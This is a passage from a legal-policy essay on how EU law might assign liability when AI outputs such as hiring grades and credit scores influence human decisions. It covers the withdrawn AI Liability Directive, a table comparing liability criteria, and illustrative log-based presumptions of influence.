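In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

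Recital 15 of the proposal excluded cases in which damage came from "a human assessment followed by a human act or omission" and the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to the human's act, so causation is no harder to establish than in a case without AI. Companies could still have been liable in these cases, but claimants would have had to rely on the ordinary national rules of proof.

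The recital's reasoning is sound for the link between the recruiter's rejection and the lost interview, which is obvious. The link between the grade and the rejection is harder to establish, and the recital would have withheld the directive's presumption there. The Washington experiment showed that one-sided recommendations can sway people who read the CVs and make their own choices. Companies would also have had a reason to put a person between the output and the harm, to avoid the presumption. It could have been difficult to show that this person had made no real "assessment".

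### The same four questions for each criterion

| Criterion | Can the provider know in advance? | Can the injured person prove it? | Does the duty fall on someone able to fix the fault? | Can a nominal human defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinative influence | Often not, since it depends on customers | Rarely without a presumption | Yes for a credit agency; less often in longer chains | Not if courts examine actual reliance |
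| Role and intended purpose | Mostly | No proof of influence needed, but no personal claim for compensation | Usually, for faults in the product | No, for systems that profile people |
| Defect | Partly, through testing and safety rules | More easily, thanks to the presumptions | Yes, the maker of the product or component | Hardly |
| Foreseeable reliance | Yes, if it makes the output for a known group and purpose | Only with evidence of carelessness and loss | Yes, the adviser | Probably not, if the person still relies on the advice |
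| Authorship | Yes that it is covered, but not what the system will write | Often with a screenshot | Yes, if the company that offers the system also controls it | Not if the output is published as it stands |

The AI Act gives companies the most certainty, because a developer's duties follow from the product's purpose. But a candidate cannot use those duties to get compensation. The Munich judges observed that the Act itself only lets an affected party complain to the supervisory authority, apart from any remedies under other laws. Determinative influence gives individuals rights but leaves the upstream company with much less certainty.

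Having a person nominally approve each result is only one way for a company to avoid responsibility. The company can also avoid an intended-purpose rule by declaring that its product is not for hiring, or a reliance rule by not finding out what its customers do. Both methods are cheaper than employing someone to approve results.

The criteria work least well for a flaw that only the foundation model's provider can repair, such as a tendency to mark down everyone with a foreign degree. None of the five clearly requires the provider to repair it for the candidates' sake. The product liability rules could apply to the provider, but they do not cover discrimination. Article 25(4) entitles developers to information and technical access, not to a better model. Negligence law requires a closer connection with the candidates than the provider is likely to have, and authorship mainly makes the developers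 responsible. Determinative influence does not make the provider responsible either if it is only a processor.

### Combining the criteria

Some published proposals combine several criteria. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission on liability and new technologies suggested treating cooperating companies as a "commercial and technological unit". If an injured person could show that one element of the unit caused the harm in a way that triggers liability, but not which element, all the companies would be jointly liable. The group's factors for identifying such a unit included joint marketing, technical interdependence, and how specific the combination was.

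The proposal would have helped the supply planner, who could not tell whether the extraction model, the rating model or the search agent was at fault. It would also treat providers differently according to what they did. A provider that developed and advertised a hiring product together with the developer would belong to the unit, but one whose model the developer could replace overnight probably would not. However, the planner would still have to show that some element had a fault for which the law imposes liability.

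Another combination would join influence to a purpose the provider knows about. The version that follows is an illustration assembled from the laws above, not a published proposal. It has two parts, which apply at different times:

- A provider has duties in advance if it offers its model for a listed kind of decision, such as hiring, or knows that a customer uses it that way. It must test for flaws relevant to that use, keep records and help customers explain results.
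- An affected person has a claim against the provider only if the output also had determinative influence in their case.

Splitting the test this way removes much of the uncertainty about SCHUFA-type scores, because the advance duties no longer depend on how customers behave later. The duty to test would also cover the model that marks down foreign degrees, even if no single employer follows it closely. But the first part gives providers a reason not to check how customers use their models. If one customer sent 40,000 prompts a month that all began with an instruction to grade a job applicant, a provider that checked for misuse would soon acquire duties it could have avoided by never looking.

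A legislator could extend the rule to what the provider would have noticed from information it already collects, or require customers to declare high-risk uses when they sign up, though customers might give false answers. Either would be less intrusive than making the provider search every prompt for mentions of job applicants. Companies that publish model weights would mostly remain outside the rule, since they usually have neither the prompts nor the declarations.

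Logs could make influence easier to prove. The same expert group recommended that manufacturers build logging into their technology where appropriate. Under this proposal, if the logs were missing or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume whatever the missing information was needed to prove. The new product liability rules contain a narrower presumption that applies to defects.

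One could extend this idea, again as an illustration, to influence over human decisions. As under the German presumption, an adverse decision soon after an output would count as evidence of influence, but the company could rebut it only with records made at the time. For example, a log showing that the recruiter entered a rejection at 10:02 and first opened the grade at 10:05 would be enough. It would not be enough to log that the recruiter spent four minutes on the CV, because the recruiter might have seen the grade first and let it affect how they read the CV.

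Records of scores and outcomes alone would also not be enough, as the example of the two lenders with identical records showed. To rebut the presumption, a lender would need records of the judgements its employees made before they saw the score.

Such a rule would also need longer retention periods. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but in the Austrian mail-order case, the credit check was already two years old when the man asked about it.

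The presumption would work best against the employer, which decides when recruiters see the grade and can record what they did before seeing it. It would be harder to justify against the foundation-model provider. Even a provider with perfect records can only show what its model returned, so it could lose a case because the employer had deleted its own logs. To protect itself, the provider could make record-keeping a condition of using its model for hiring, but it would then have to admit that it knows the model is used that way.
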